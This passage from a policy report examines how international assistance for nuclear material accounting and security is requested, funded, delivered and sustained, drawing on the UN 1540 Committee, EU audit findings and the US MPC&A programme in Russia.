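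In paragraph 7 the Council recognised that some states might need help, and it invited, but did not oblige, others to offer it "in response to specific requests". The 1540 Committee, which consists of the Council's fifteen current members and has a Group of Experts of up to nine people, matches requests with offers and describes itself as a clearing house. Its experts can help a government write a report, a plan or a request, as far as the Committee's resources and voluntary contributions allow. The Committee has no budget of its own for projects, so somebody else has to pay for a spectrometer or a training course. The EU's Centres of Excellence, by contrast, can follow a needs assessment with an EU-funded project.

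### From a request to a delivery

A government first decides which kind of help it wants. The UN's research institute on crime and justice describes two kinds (UNICRI, 2024). The Committee can give direct support, which covers drafting and technical advice at national events, or it can act as a matchmaker and look for an outside provider of legal reviews, equipment or training. Most help with nuclear accounting would therefore fall under matchmaking.

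The government then fills in a template with the area and main aim of its request, the relevant paragraph of the resolution, a detailed description of the help it wants and any related help it has already received. Its mission in New York sends the completed template to the Committee's chair with a diplomatic note. A government can also put its request in a national report or an action plan.

A vague request can stall before any donor sees it, because it lacks the detail a donor needs to estimate the cost. Suppose a state with one research reactor and a few drums of uranium compounds asks for "support in implementing paragraph 3(a)". A donor would have to send someone just to find out what that means. If the state instead asked for one hand-held gamma spectrometer, training for four inspectors and two return visits, so that its authority could check the reactor's yearly inventory, the donor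 could estimate the cost in an afternoon. But writing the second request takes an official who already understands the problem fairly well, and the states with the weakest authorities are the least likely to have one.

The Committee developed the template partly to make requests more specific, and its experts will help a government fill it in. Going by UNICRI's explanation, though, a state has to describe past assistance but not how it will later maintain the equipment or replace the trained staff.

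Once the form is complete, the Committee sends it to the states and organisations that offer help. Under procedures the Committee adopted in 2010, requests were to reach potential donors within a week, according to the International Peace Institute's *Guide to UN Counterterrorism* (2012). A long wait is more likely afterwards, while a donor decides whether the request suits its budget, its priorities and its relations with the requesting government.

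If a donor accepts, it has to find the money and agree on the work with the recipient. In March 2026 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which supports the Committee, met other UN bodies and regional coordinators to discuss sharing the costs of this work. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that they named donors' budget constraints and differing financial and administrative rules among the obstacles, and that money was becoming scarcer and harder to win. About two weeks earlier, organisations active in Latin America and the Caribbean had mapped the region's pending requests at a meeting in Washington to see how they could make better use of available resources.

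The last step is reporting back. The Committee's staff prepare periodic reports on the status of requests. They prepared three in 2024 and one in the first half of 2025. In October 2025, the chair told an open briefing that the Committee was receiving feedback from states on their pending requests (1540 Committee, 2025). Such feedback can confirm that help arrived, but it comes too early to show whether the help lasted.

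### Many offers, few requests

An offer on the Committee's website describes in general terms what a government or organisation could provide, such as detection equipment or training for regulators. A match requires a donor to take up a particular request, and any delivery comes after that. The Committee publishes clear totals only for offers and requests.

In November 2025, 46 states and 20 organisations had offers on the list, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The Committee's August briefing, *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025), said its latest status report, from June, covered 33 requests for matchmaking from 24 states. Another 11 states had asked for direct support. With 66 potential providers for 24 states, a shortage of offers can hardly be delaying the requests.

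Some of those offers may not be backed by money or staff. In 2024 the Committee wrote to every member state and to 39 organisations and other arrangements, inviting them to update their offers. By August 2025 two states and one organisation had done so. Many of the others may never have made an offer, or may have had nothing to change. Even so, a government reading the list cannot tell which donors still have money and staff set aside.

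The Committee receives few new requests. It received six in 2020, four in 2021, none for matchmaking in 2022, and four in 2024. By August 2025 it had received no new matchmaking requests for the year. In November the chair reported five new requests for 2025 but did not specify their type.

At least 19 of the 33 requests in the June 2025 report must date from 2023 or from before 2020. There were 14 requests in total in 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024, and none for matchmaking in the first half of 2025.

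UNICRI's figures for June 2024 add up to 29 requests: 14 from Africa, eight from Asia and the Pacific, and seven from Latin America and the Caribbean. If UNICRI counted the same kind of request as the Committee, the list grew by four in the following year. At most four new requests can have arrived in that time, so the Committee cannot have removed any. Either no request was completed in those twelve months, or the Committee keeps completed requests on the list. The totals fit both explanations, which have very different implications for how well matchmaking works.

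The chair gave no figure for matches or completed projects in either briefing, and no breakdown by type of weapon or by paragraph. The share of requests about nuclear accounting therefore cannot be calculated from these totals. A breakdown by paragraph would not reveal that share either, because UNICRI's guide has a single category for everything under 3(a). A state that wants a stock register for dangerous pathogens would choose the same category as one that wants scales for uranium.

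Most of the recent activity does not seem to be about accounting for nuclear material. The Committee's first technical reference guide, approved in 2025, is about export controls. Several of the events that UNODA reported for early 2026 were also about export controls, including a four-day course in India for more than 20 officials from nine countries and a seminar in Tokyo with officials from 29 countries.

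### Costa Rica's plan and Benin's request

Costa Rica, for example, has received help under the resolution with its work on a national action plan. The Organization of American States (OAS) led a first workshop in August 2025. UNODA, the Committee and the OAS held a second in San José in April 2026, with German funding. More than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions worked to turn the government's priorities into measures for the plan. UNODA presents this as a nationally led process with foreign support, rather than as a request that the Committee matched with a donor.

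The workshops were useful because they brought together ministries that may seldom discuss these subjects with one another. But this kind of help is still far from producing a material balance. After two workshops in nine months, Costa Rica was still drafting a plan for the whole resolution. A plan can identify a missing law or instrument and can include a request for assistance, but the state then has to find a donor for each item. By November 2025 the Committee had received 48 such plans from 39 states.

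NNSA counted Benin as a success after its workshop there in fiscal 2019. In July 2025, the 1540 Committee's *What's New?* page announced requests for assistance from Benin and Guatemala. Three weeks later, the chair told the Council that no new matchmaking requests had arrived that year, so both governments had probably asked for direct support, unless their requests dated from the year before. Benin's request may have had nothing to do with nuclear material, but it shows that a government one donor reports as a success can still be asking for help in a related field six years later.

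### A ten-year mandate and an understaffed Committee

In November 2022 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2663, which extended the Committee's mandate to 30 November 2032, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). Two earlier, short extensions had given the Committee time to finish a comprehensive review of how states were carrying out Resolution 1540. The chair has since cited the review as evidence of "significant progress", while calling full implementation a long-term task. Resolution 2663 also directs the Committee to review how well its matching mechanism works. In November 2024 the Committee replaced its 2018 procedures to share requests, process replies and deliver help faster.

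The vote was unanimous, but the negotiations were difficult, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022), and one dispute was over the role of the experts. Earlier that year, Russia had warned against the Committee becoming "an invigilator, controller or judge", and against giving the experts powers to interfere in states' internal affairs. Security Council Report's *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022) adds that both Russia and China wanted member states to keep the leading role.

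Russia's argument has some merit when applied to assistance. A government will be less willing to describe its weaknesses to a body that might use the description against it, and the Committee stresses that it neither investigates violations nor imposes sanctions. But if the experts may not judge a national system, they can't tell a donor whether its last project improved anything.

Staffing is a more immediate problem. A full group of nine experts would each have to cover more than 20 member states, across three kinds of weapon, and the group has had vacancies. In August 2025 the chair asked the Council to fill them. The Committee was also still negotiating its programme of work for a period due to end the following January. By March 2026 the Council had not appointed that year's committee chairs, so the United States, as the Council's president for the month, gave the annual briefing. Many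 members again called for the vacancies to be filled.

Supporters of the Committee want the Council to remove these obstacles. The UK government used its statement at the March meeting, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, to call for the immediate reversal of any action that might hinder the Committee's work and to repeat its offer of legal and regulatory expertise. All the Council's members said the resolution was still relevant. Many looked ahead to the next comprehensive review, due in 2027, for which the Committee has begun updating its records on each state.

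More experts would help draft requests and chase replies, but they would not give the Committee any money for projects. A well-written request could still wait for years if no donor wanted to fund it.

### What the records say about capacity

The number of requests is a poor measure of how many states need help. As the 1540 Committee notes, many states use programmes that existed before the resolution, including the IAEA's. A safeguards authority with a measurement problem has good reason to go straight to the IAEA or NNSA, which have specialists and sometimes money, rather than through a diplomatic mission in New York. Help obtained this way will not appear on the Committee's list of requests. A short list could mean that states can manage without help, that they have gone elsewhere, or that they have stopped expecting an answer.

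A request is better evidence about the state that made it, because it shows that officials recognised a gap and were prepared to admit it. Comparing it with a later request from the same state could show whether the gap had closed. That comparison would need the full text of both requests, because a request for help with a first nuclear law and a request for spare parts count the same in the totals.

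The Committee also keeps a matrix of the steps each state has taken under the resolution. A blank box means only that the Committee has no information. An "X" means that the Committee considers that the state has taken a required step or has cited a specific law or measure as evidence. By the Committee's own account, an "X" does not necessarily mean that the state has fully met the obligation. For example, a state could get an "X" for a law that requires a yearly physical inventory of nuclear material, even if nobody at its only reactor had ever carried one out. Officials at a Japanese-Philippine forum in March 2026 similarly no longer thought that licensing procedures and control lists were enough to judge an export control system by.

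## What EU auditors found in the Centres of Excellence

Unlike the 1540 Committee, the EU's Centres of Excellence can pay for projects. They have been examined twice by the European Court of Auditors, which is independent of the European Commission, the EU executive that runs the programme. The court's auditors could read internal files and question the people involved, so their findings go well beyond the counts of courses and trainees that NNSA and ISCN publish. But they learned little about what recipients did with the help, because hardly anyone had recorded it.

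### A network of officials

Most of the people in the Centres of Excellence are officials who already work for their own governments. The EU launched the network in May 2010 to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks outside its borders. Each partner government appoints an official, called the national focal point, to represent it in the programme, and is meant to set up a national team from the ministries, agencies and research bodies that deal with these risks. Eight regional secretariats support the focal points and organise meetings between them, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018). In October 2017 the network had 58 partner countries, including Saudi Arabia and the two states that NNSA counts as successes, Benin and Liberia.

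SIPRI's *The EU's CBRN Centres of Excellence Initiative after Six Years* (2017) describes the method as "bottom-up", meaning that countries identify their own needs. The national team answers about 300 questions, such as whether the country has laws and institutions for the safety and security of dangerous materials. Experts from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which devised the questionnaire, help with the answers, but the country assesses itself. The gaps it finds become the basis for a national action plan. Countries discuss common needs at regional meetings and send proposals to the Commission, which decides what to fund. They can propose a project without having finished a plan, and the Commission also proposes some projects itself.

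Accounting for nuclear material is a very small part of this work. Commission experts recommended that countries begin by identifying and securing their dangerous materials, but the auditors found only three projects that focused on identifying facilities and the material in them. The 2018 report lists 66 projects, on subjects from disease outbreaks to falsified medicines. Seven are exclusively radiological or nuclear. The only one of the 66 with "safeguards" in its title is a university master's programme in Thailand with a budget of about €620,000.

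One project, perhaps the closest to a national accounting system, was meant to develop procedures for managing and exchanging data on materials under regulatory control. It covered all four kinds of risk in seven regions on a budget of €400,000, or less than €60,000 per region. That might pay for guidelines and some meetings, but probably not for a working database in each country.

The audit is therefore less useful on material balances than on how such help reaches a country and whether the work continues afterwards. Both matter as much to a safeguards authority as to a border service or a public health laboratory.

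### How the auditors worked

A performance audit examines whether a programme is achieving its aims and using its money well, whereas a financial audit checks whether accounts are correct and spending was legal. The European Court of Auditors (2014) first looked at how the Commission had set up the centres, and concluded that they could help reduce risks but several elements were unfinished. According to a summary on CBRNE Central, the complicated organisation had delayed the first projects, and the needs assessments had been slow to start.

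For the second audit, between February and October 2017, the auditors also examined how the programme handled risk, what it had done in partner countries and how the Commission monitored results. They reviewed documents, interviewed officials and visited Georgia, Jordan and Lebanon, where they spoke to people from the regional secretariats, the national focal points and the EU's delegations (its embassies). In all, they interviewed 15 project beneficiaries and three contractors. They sent a survey to all eight secretariats and to samples of other participants, and 41 of the 61 recipients replied.

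Only 11 of the network's 57 focal points answered the survey. The auditors visited three countries, all in the EU's neighbourhood, which has priority in the programme, and two of them host a regional secretariat. A country far from Europe with a small regulator may have had a different experience.

With these methods, auditors can reliably establish dates, waiting times and gaps in the files, but they can't as easily tell whether a country has become more capable. A focal point who hopes for another project may not want to tell an EU auditor that the last one failed. An interview also won't show whether an inspector can use a detector correctly, because someone would have to watch the inspector at work to find out.

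The Commission's replies appear in the same document as the findings, so readers can see where it disagrees.

### What happened to the 2014 recommendations

The auditors made six recommendations in 2014. Four years later they judged that the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service had fully carried out three of them.

| Recommendation in 2014 | Progress by 2018 | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
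| Concentrate funding where it matters most for EU security | None | The Commission did not select projects by risk |
| Add technical expertise to the regional secretariats | Full | Six on-site experts supported seven of the eight secretariats |
| Give EU delegations a larger role | Partial | Delegations were more involved, but did too little to win political support |
| Involve partner countries in starting and carrying out projects | Full | Among later projects, 20 came from the regions and nine from the Commission |
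| Shorten the time between proposal and project | Partial | The average was still more than 18 months |
| Improve cooperation between the bodies that decide and those that implement | Full | Coordination meetings resumed in 2014 |

The auditors thought the Commission had spread the money too thinly by letting more countries join and considering proposals in the order they arrived. The Commission disputed this, replying that it favoured the proposals that were most ready and that a voluntary programme would lose credibility if the EU forced topics on its partners. It also pointed out that Ebola had threatened Europeans even though the outbreak was well outside the EU's neighbourhood, and that the war in Syria had made regional projects in the Middle East hard to start.

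The figures partly support both sides. The three regions with the most direct risks to the EU had about a third of the partner countries but received 43% of all project money. However, two of them, the Middle East and North Africa–Sahel, were among the regions that received the least from the later projects.

The Commission's point about willingness holds for accounting, because a government that never wanted a system is unlikely to pay for one after the EU leaves. But when the EU funds proposals as they become ready, it favours countries whose officials can already write good ones, as does matching requests under Resolution 1540.

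### Waiting for workshops and projects

The EU gave the network €109 million for 2009–2013 and €130 million for 2014–2020. Because the second period was longer, the yearly average fell from about €22 million to €19 million. Between the two audits, the number of partner countries grew from 43 to 58. If the EU had divided the money equally, each country's share would have dropped from about €510,000 a year to about €330,000, including the cost of running the network.

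Staff time fell even faster, from 200 person-months at the Joint Research Centre for the programme in 2015 to 105 in 2017, although more countries were asking for help with their questionnaires and plans. By October 2017, countries waited an average of 19 months for a workshop, counted from their request or their previous workshop. Only 26 of the 58 countries had finished the questionnaire and 18 had an action plan, including four that had drawn one up without the EU's questionnaire method.

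Some of the shortfall had other causes. The exercise was voluntary, and political instability made planning difficult in several countries. The Commission called the programme "a bit a victim of its own success". It saw the queue as a good sign because governments had at first hesitated to share sensitive information with the EU. The Commission may be right, but a queue is still a problem for an official who has persuaded several ministries to take part and then has to keep them involved for a year and a half.

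The delays can add up. Suppose a country waits the average time for a workshop on its questionnaire, the average time again for one on its action plan, and then 18 months for a project to start:

19 + 19 + 18 = 56 months.

This is more than four and a half years before any training or equipment arrives. If a fifth of an office's staff left each year, only about 35% of those who made the request would still be there when the project began. Actual waits varied, and some countries had proposed projects long before they finished a plan. One project on managing chemicals in South-East Asia took 41 months from when the idea was first formulated, in April 2014, to its start in September 2017.

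### Teams, exercises and laws

The auditors saw the national teams and the beginnings of regional cooperation as the programme's two main successes. By October 2017 all but one of the partner countries had a focal point. The report gives a total of 46 countries with a national team, though its regional figures add up to 44. Such a team could also help with nuclear accounting, because a safeguards authority needs information from the officials who license research reactors, control imports and investigate thefts, and they often work for different ministries.

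In March 2018, after a theft of radiological material in Burkina Faso, the country's focal point immediately contacted his counterpart in Mali to discuss what they could do at the border. This is the Commission's best example of a team at work. It is a single case that the Commission chose, but it describes officials using the network, whereas most of the record consists of meetings and deliveries.

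Many of the teams had little authority, however. The auditors found that the teams' legal status and the focal points' mandates were limited, and that the teams lacked money and their members lacked time. In some countries, the EU-paid on-site experts helped organise the team's meetings. The auditors did not think this support could continue in the long term. A team that meets only when a foreign expert arranges it will probably stop meeting when the contract ends.

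Participants valued the exercises most. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through their response to an incident, and in a field exercise they carry it out with their own people and equipment. In February 2016, before the Gulf region had any project of its own, its secretariat organised a tabletop exercise on detecting and responding to nuclear material. The United Arab Emirates and an international partnership against nuclear terrorism paid most of the cost, and the region planned a second exercise for 2018–2019. Funding from a partner government is a better sign that an activity will continue than praise in a survey, although the Emirates can afford exercises that many other partners cannot.

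Some countries also changed their laws. Zambia revised its legal framework and set up a national counter-terrorism centre, for which it won a prize from the programme. The report does not cover how the centre worked afterwards.

Georgia's action plan for 2015–2019 had 30 priorities and 118 measures, and officials met every year, with donors present, to review progress. In November 2017 a major donor from outside the EU announced that all its future assistance in the field would follow the plan. This could considerably help a small administration, which would otherwise have to fit its work around each donor's preferences. But Georgia had written the plan without the EU's questionnaire, so the programme was not solely responsible for these results.

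### What continued after the projects

Most projects had delivered at least some of their planned outputs, but according to paragraph 60 of the 2018 report, most were stand-alone activities without a longer-term plan. The "vast majority" of those the auditors examined had no provisions for sustaining the results. Some had given emergency services specialised equipment in countries that lacked basic equipment, so the activities were often too advanced for local capacities. National budgets for this work were small. Only "a handful" of training activities, including courses to train future trainers, had continued after their projects ended.

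This is better evidence of lasting results than the programme counts are, because the auditors looked at finished projects. By the dates in the report's project list, 27 had ended by the end of 2015, around two years before the audit closed. That is long enough to see whether anyone has repeated a course, but perhaps too short to see whether a government will replace expensive equipment.

However, the auditors did not say exactly how many training activities had continued, or out of how many. They also did not compare these with the ones that ended, so the report doesn't show why a few survived. The host institution may have had its own budget, or one determined person may have kept the course going, and the difference would matter to anyone designing a new programme.

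The Commission's own monitoring could not fill the gap. It had finished six reports based on visits by outside experts for 60 projects, and one of the six covered the on-site experts rather than an ordinary project. The Commission replied that it used such visits only for a sample of projects above €1 million and had asked the Joint Research Centre to evaluate every project. But all the Centre's evaluations were desk-based, and a third were incomplete because documents were missing. Final evaluations appeared on average 19 months after a project's final report. Mid-project evaluations were not ready until the project was nearly over, so their advice often came too late to use.

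The programme also wasted money because it kept poor records. Its web portal had no inventory of what earlier projects had produced, and some contractors repeated introductory courses without reusing existing material. Almost 70% of projects lacked clear objectives and relevant indicators of their effects, so the auditors could not assess whether countries had become better able to deal with the risks.

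The auditors concluded that the network "has contributed to mitigating" the threats, but this is harder to interpret because they could not measure the improvement in capacity. They may have based the conclusion on the teams, laws and exercises they had seen. These make some improvement likely, but they don't show how much capacity improved or how long the improvement lasted.

The Commission admitted that its objectives and indicators were weak. In a one-sentence reply to paragraph 60, it said it hoped that greater involvement of EU delegations would help results last. It accepted all six of the auditors' new recommendations, including one to define outcome indicators by December 2019. But none would have required each project to plan for maintenance, local funding or replacing trained staff. The closest was a recommendation to look for other sources of money, which could also run out if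 they were other donors.

### The centres after 2018

The network has continued to grow. A recent EU booklet puts it at 63 partner countries in eight regions, according to PreventionWeb's *15 years of international cooperation through the EU CBRN Risk Mitigation Centres*. The booklet presents legal reforms, laboratory upgrades and cross-border exercises as achievements. Like NNSA's reports on INSEP, it is a self-report and can't replace an audit.

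The centres' current budget is harder to establish. For 2021–2027, the EU merged several of its funds for external action into one €79.5 billion fund, Global Europe. So far, security measures have come mainly from the fund's programme for peace, stability and conflict prevention, but neither the fund's total nor the programme's shows how much goes to the centres.

It is also unclear how many of the 2018 recommendations the Commission carried out. The European Court of Auditors usually checks about three years after a report. Its annual report for 2018 followed up recommendations from 2015, so a check on the centres would have been due in the report for 2021. The best later evidence on how the Commission monitors such work comes from an audit of a different programme, the Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation. The same Commission department, renamed since 2018, manages that programme.

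### EU money for nuclear safety and safeguards

The Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation is closer to nuclear accounting than most of the centres' work. One of its three objectives is to establish effective safeguards for nuclear material outside the EU, and it can help the organisations that run a country's SSAC. The other two are reactor and radiation safety, and the management of waste and old nuclear sites. The EU allocated about €300 million in grants for this work in each of its last two budget periods. The European Court of Auditors published its findings in *International nuclear safety cooperation* on 4 March 2026.

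The auditors examined 14 of the 173 contracts that the instrument had financed between 2014 and 2024. The sample covered Armenia, Iran, Ukraine and Central Asia, and much of the money went to large works at Chornobyl and at old uranium mines. The overall results may therefore not fully apply to safeguards training, which doesn't require a donor to build anything.

Only two of the 14 contracts delivered their outputs on their original schedule. Delays ranged from 11 to 48 months, and one contract, for a water monitoring system in Central Asia, expired without producing any of its main outputs. The main causes were the pandemic and the failure to secure agreements with the countries concerned. At Chornobyl, construction was technically difficult, and the war later caused further delays and damage.

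Iran is the clearest safeguards case in the report. The EU began to support nuclear safety and safeguards there under the 2015 nuclear agreement, which the United States left in 2018 and Iran began to breach in 2019. The Commission still signed two new contracts, in December 2021 and November 2023, worth a combined €11.6 million. One was signed 16 months after the decision to finance it, and the other 53 months after. Officials on both sides then faced travel restrictions, and renewed sanctions made equipment hard to deliver.

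The auditors concluded that the work in Iran was done mainly for political reasons, rather than because the safety risk was especially serious. The Commission defended it as a way to keep cooperation and dialogue going. That may have been a good reason to fund the work, but help that depends on a diplomatic agreement is liable to stall when the agreement fails.

The EU has helped Armenia more steadily. It has supported the country's nuclear regulator and only nuclear power plant without a break since the 1990s, but both are still short of staff or expertise. The auditors noted that foreign help had reduced the gaps in expertise but had not made the country self-sufficient. At the end of 2024, five more EU projects were under way, worth about €12 million.

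None of the agreements in the sample required the recipient to use and maintain what the EU had paid for over a minimum period. Such a clause would cost the EU very little, but it could not give a poor regulator the money to repair an instrument. The one supply contract that the auditors examined included a first set of spare parts and support during installation, which can keep equipment working for the first few years.

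Monitoring was also still weak. Nine of the 14 contracts had a table of objectives and indicators, but seven of those tables tracked the delivery of activities and not their effects. Outside experts had reviewed only five of the contracts. Eight years earlier, the auditors had criticised the Centres of Excellence for the same lack of attention to outcomes, so the problem probably has causes beyond the design of one programme.

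In its reply, the European Commission (2026) agreed to collect information, after a project ends, on whether recipients use what the EU funded. The auditors had recommended doing this by the end of 2028, with visits where necessary. The Commission also agreed to include outcome indicators in its grants, but warned that these are "inherently difficult" to set and measure in nuclear safety. This objection is fair where the aim is to prevent accidents, which are so rare that several years without one are weak evidence that a project worked.

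Safeguards accounting is easier to measure because an authority knows whether its last report reached the IAEA on time, whether its inspectors attended the latest physical inventory, and when donated instruments were last calibrated. The European Commission (2025) has proposed continuing the funding instrument in the 2028–2034 budget, so it could write follow-up questions on these points into the new contracts.

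## Nuclear sites in Russia before and after US support ended

The EU's auditors could say little about lasting results because few people had gone back to the recipients after a project ended. There is more evidence on the American programme of material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A) in Russia. Auditors toured sites while the work was under way, American specialists repeatedly rated the same 25 sites on how well they could look after their own systems, and the end of nearly all support can be dated to December 2014. This makes it the best-documented large case of a donor paying for nuclear accounting and then leaving. However, the Americans lost access to the sites at the same time, so there is very little evidence from afterwards.

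The programme was meant to stop theft in a nuclear-weapon state, so a site could run an excellent MPC&A system without sending the IAEA a report. Russia also had a large nuclear industry with many trained engineers, unlike a country whose safeguards authority has two officials. But both need people to calibrate the scales, train new staff and buy spare parts.

Most of the evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress and has reported on this one since the 1990s.

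### What the programme installed

The Soviet Union had protected its nuclear material mainly by watching its workers closely and punishing them severely. After it collapsed, nuclear workers' wages often came late and crime grew, which gave people a motive and an opportunity to steal. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), about 603 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium were at risk, enough for almost 40,000 bombs. Much of it was in forms that one or two people could carry away.

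The US Department of Energy began joint work with Russia in 1993 and set up the MPC&A programme in 1995. Teams from its national laboratories worked with Russian staff to install fences, strong doors and cameras to keep people away from the material, and seals and badges to control who handled it. They also supplied measuring instruments and databases so that staff could tell how much material a site had and where it was.

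GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) describes two stages of work. "Rapid" upgrades took six to twelve months and were mostly simple. Workers bricked up windows and strengthened doors, and the site began requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled nuclear material. "Comprehensive" upgrades usually took another 18 to 24 months. They added sensors, alarm stations and computerised accounting, so most of the accounting came in this second stage.

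This makes the department's totals hard to interpret. By the end of fiscal 2006 it reported 175 buildings "secured" in Russia and other countries, but comprehensive upgrades were still under way at 51 of them. The count also included two power plants, in Lithuania and Ukraine, that had never held weapons-usable material. The department agreed to remove them after GAO pointed out the mistake.

At Mayak, a large plutonium producer, the programme put one-ton interlocking concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. Each container also had a bar code and a tamper-resistant seal. With little maintenance, the blocks will probably still be able to slow down a thief decades from now. The bar codes are useful only while the site has a working scanner and database, and staff who investigate when a container is missing.

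### What auditors saw at nine sites

By February 2001 the department had installed complete or partial systems in 115 buildings, which held 192 of the 603 tonnes. Eighty-one of those buildings had complete systems and held 86 tonnes. The other 34 had only rapid upgrades.

American teams had no physical access to 104 of the 252 buildings that needed systems. Of these, 93 were at nuclear weapons laboratories, and Russia was unwilling to open them because of its secrecy laws. The teams needed access partly to check what they were protecting. At Tomsk-7, a weapons site in Siberia, the team did not do this and installed systems around material that posed little risk.

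GAO auditors visited nine sites where the department had installed systems, and found problems with how three of them used the systems. At one, staff left the gate to the central storage facility open and unguarded during the day so that employees did not have to use the combination lock. At another, the guards ignored metal detectors that went off as the auditors walked in. The radiation monitors there were not working, and an intruder could easily have cut the exposed alarm cables. The third site had received heavy containers that bolt to the floor, but some were empty while staff kept nuclear material in older, weaker ones.

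Most of these faults would not show up in a count of equipment delivered, since the gate had a good lock and the new containers had arrived. The sites presumably knew that auditors were coming, so conditions on an ordinary day may have been worse. But the auditors reported no such problems at the other six sites, and they concluded that the programme was reducing the risk of theft.

The department's own review team was less likely to notice an open gate, because it generally did not visit the sites. It worked mainly from documents and meetings with the people who had installed the systems. In 1999 and 2000 it reviewed 30 sites and judged that the new systems were reducing the risk at 22 of them.

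In 1997 the department asked Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for a more systematic way to measure whether the systems worked. The laboratory devised a method with 30 elements, including access controls, alarm tests and the performance of guards. Evaluators could have recorded a baseline for each site and tracked changes over the years, but the department found the method too complex and time-consuming and never adopted it. Checking even five or six of the elements every year would have shown more about lasting results than a count of buildings.

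In 2001 GAO recommended that the department monitor the sites over the long term. The department chose off-the-shelf video cameras, which would let Russian officials check that guards were at their posts and staff were following key procedures. In 2002 it bought cameras for sites run by Rosatom, the state body in charge of most of Russia's nuclear industry, before Rosatom had agreed to them, and Rosatom refused. GAO later found that by the end of fiscal 2006 only five sites with weapons-usable material had the cameras, none of them Rosatom's, and that the department had spent about $270,000 storing and maintaining unused equipment, including 367 cameras.

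### How long the sites would need support

At first, the department expected to support each site for up to three years after installing its system, with warranties, spare parts, training and help with written procedures. By 2001, department officials thought some sites would need longer because they were poor, needed technical help with the equipment or gave security a low priority, while others might need less. Officials at six of the nine sites GAO visited said they would have difficulty operating the systems without help.

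In 1995 the department assumed that Russia would be economically stable enough by 2000 to maintain the systems, but the Russian economy collapsed in August 1998. The department revised its estimate, and now expected the programme to take until 2020 to complete and cost about $2.2 billion. About a third of this was to help Russia operate and regulate the systems, almost as much as the department expected to spend installing the remaining ones. It had little experience to base these figures on, since it had only begun to support a handful of small sites that already had complete systems.

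In 2002 Congress set a much earlier deadline of January 2013 for the department to hand over a system that Russia could support alone. It later extended the deadline to January 2018.

Some sites in other former Soviet states also needed help for much longer than three years. The department finished its upgrades at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan in September 1997 and at a research institute in Kyiv a month later. It still planned to pay for extended warranties at both in fiscal 2007. Both sites may have been able to manage alone by then, but nobody had tested this because the department was still supporting them.

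### Two sites the Americans returned to

Better evidence comes from a site in Russia where American visits stopped for a few years. The department finished its upgrades there in 1998, and Russia then refused it access from 1999 through 2002. When American officials returned in September 2002, they found the equipment in what GAO called "a severe state of disrepair". Repairs and replacements cost the United States about $800,000.

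This is a clear failure, because the site had a complete system and could not keep it working for four years. The department had made no specific plans for maintaining it, and the site was dealing with the aftermath of the 1998 crisis. A richer site with a maintenance contract might have done better. GAO does not name the site or say how many other sites had equipment that survived after access lapsed, so this case does not show how common such failures were.

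The evidence from Belarus is less clear. The department finished a first phase of upgrades at a nuclear research centre at Sosny in December 1997, after which American sanctions prevented further work. A team visiting in June 2003 noted several security deficiencies that needed immediate attention. Equipment may have broken down since the upgrades, or the first phase may never have been enough. The US State Department set aside about $1.85 million for design work and further upgrades, but Belarus suspended the project over concerns about sharing information with foreigners. By early 2007 none of the money had been spent.

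### Seven things a site needs

In 2004 the department issued interim guidelines on what a site would need in order to manage without American help, and later revised them. The guidelines divide the task into seven elements. The table gives the 2013 version, as described in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020).

| Element | What an evaluator looks for |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Clear responsibilities, and plans that the site has made itself |
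| Documentation | Written procedures that follow Russian regulations |
| Training | A funded training programme at the site, with a schedule |
| Cost analysis | Known costs of running and replacing equipment |
| Maintenance, repair and calibration | A list of equipment and its needs, with spare parts or service contracts |
| Performance testing | Regular reviews that find faults and correct them |
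| Configuration management | A check that changes to the system do not weaken it |

When a donor gives a fuel plant a scale for weighing uranium, the plant has to make somebody responsible for it, write down how to use it, and train the operators and their successors. It should know what a new scale costs and have a contract for calibration and repairs. Staff should test the scale with known weights. If the plant later rearranges its production line, someone has to check that all the uranium still passes over the scale. Doing six of these seven tasks well may be of little use if the plant fails at the other one. A scale that is never calibrated can produce wrong balances for years, even if its manual is excellent.

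American project teams rated each site on each element as low, medium, high or unknown. For the same 25 sites, GAO compared the ratings in its classified 2010 document with the latest ones, mostly from 2012 to 2014. The number of high ratings had risen by about half, and the number of low ratings had fallen by about half, but many sites still had low ratings. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2010), a public version of GAO's classified document, appeared in December 2010.

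The 2020 comparison gives the percentage changes but not the number of ratings behind them, and the outcome depends heavily on those numbers. Seven elements at 25 sites produce 175 ratings in each round. If 40 were high and 80 low in the first round, the second would have about 60 high and 40 low, and most observers would be fairly pleased. If the first round had 20 high and 120 low, the same percentage changes would leave about 30 high and 60 low, still twice as many low ratings as high ones.

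The ratings also came from the teams that had done the work. They knew the sites best, but they had reasons to see progress, and perhaps also to leave some problems on the list while they wanted more funding. The department changed some of its descriptions of the elements in 2013, although officials told GAO that the ratings were still comparable. The 25 sites included only places where Russia had agreed to cooperate, which left out major facilities in three closed cities.

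The improvement was probably real. The same teams recorded many concerns about the sites in their final reports, and they would have had little reason to do so if they had only wanted to look successful. The most common concerns included funding, performance testing and guard response. Of the seven elements, organisation improved the most and received the most high ratings. It may also be one of the easiest to improve, because a site can appoint a manager and write a plan without buying anything.

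However, a good rating in 2014 was a forecast. The United States was still helping to maintain a site's system when the teams judged whether the site could maintain it on its own.

### What happened in December 2014

The main agreement for American nuclear security assistance to Russia expired in June 2013, but work at the sites continued under another agreement. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014, the United States imposed sanctions, and in December Russia ended nearly all the cooperation, though some projects under existing contracts continued. NNSA, which by then ran the programme, had been gradually handing responsibility to Russia and had expected to continue until January 2018.

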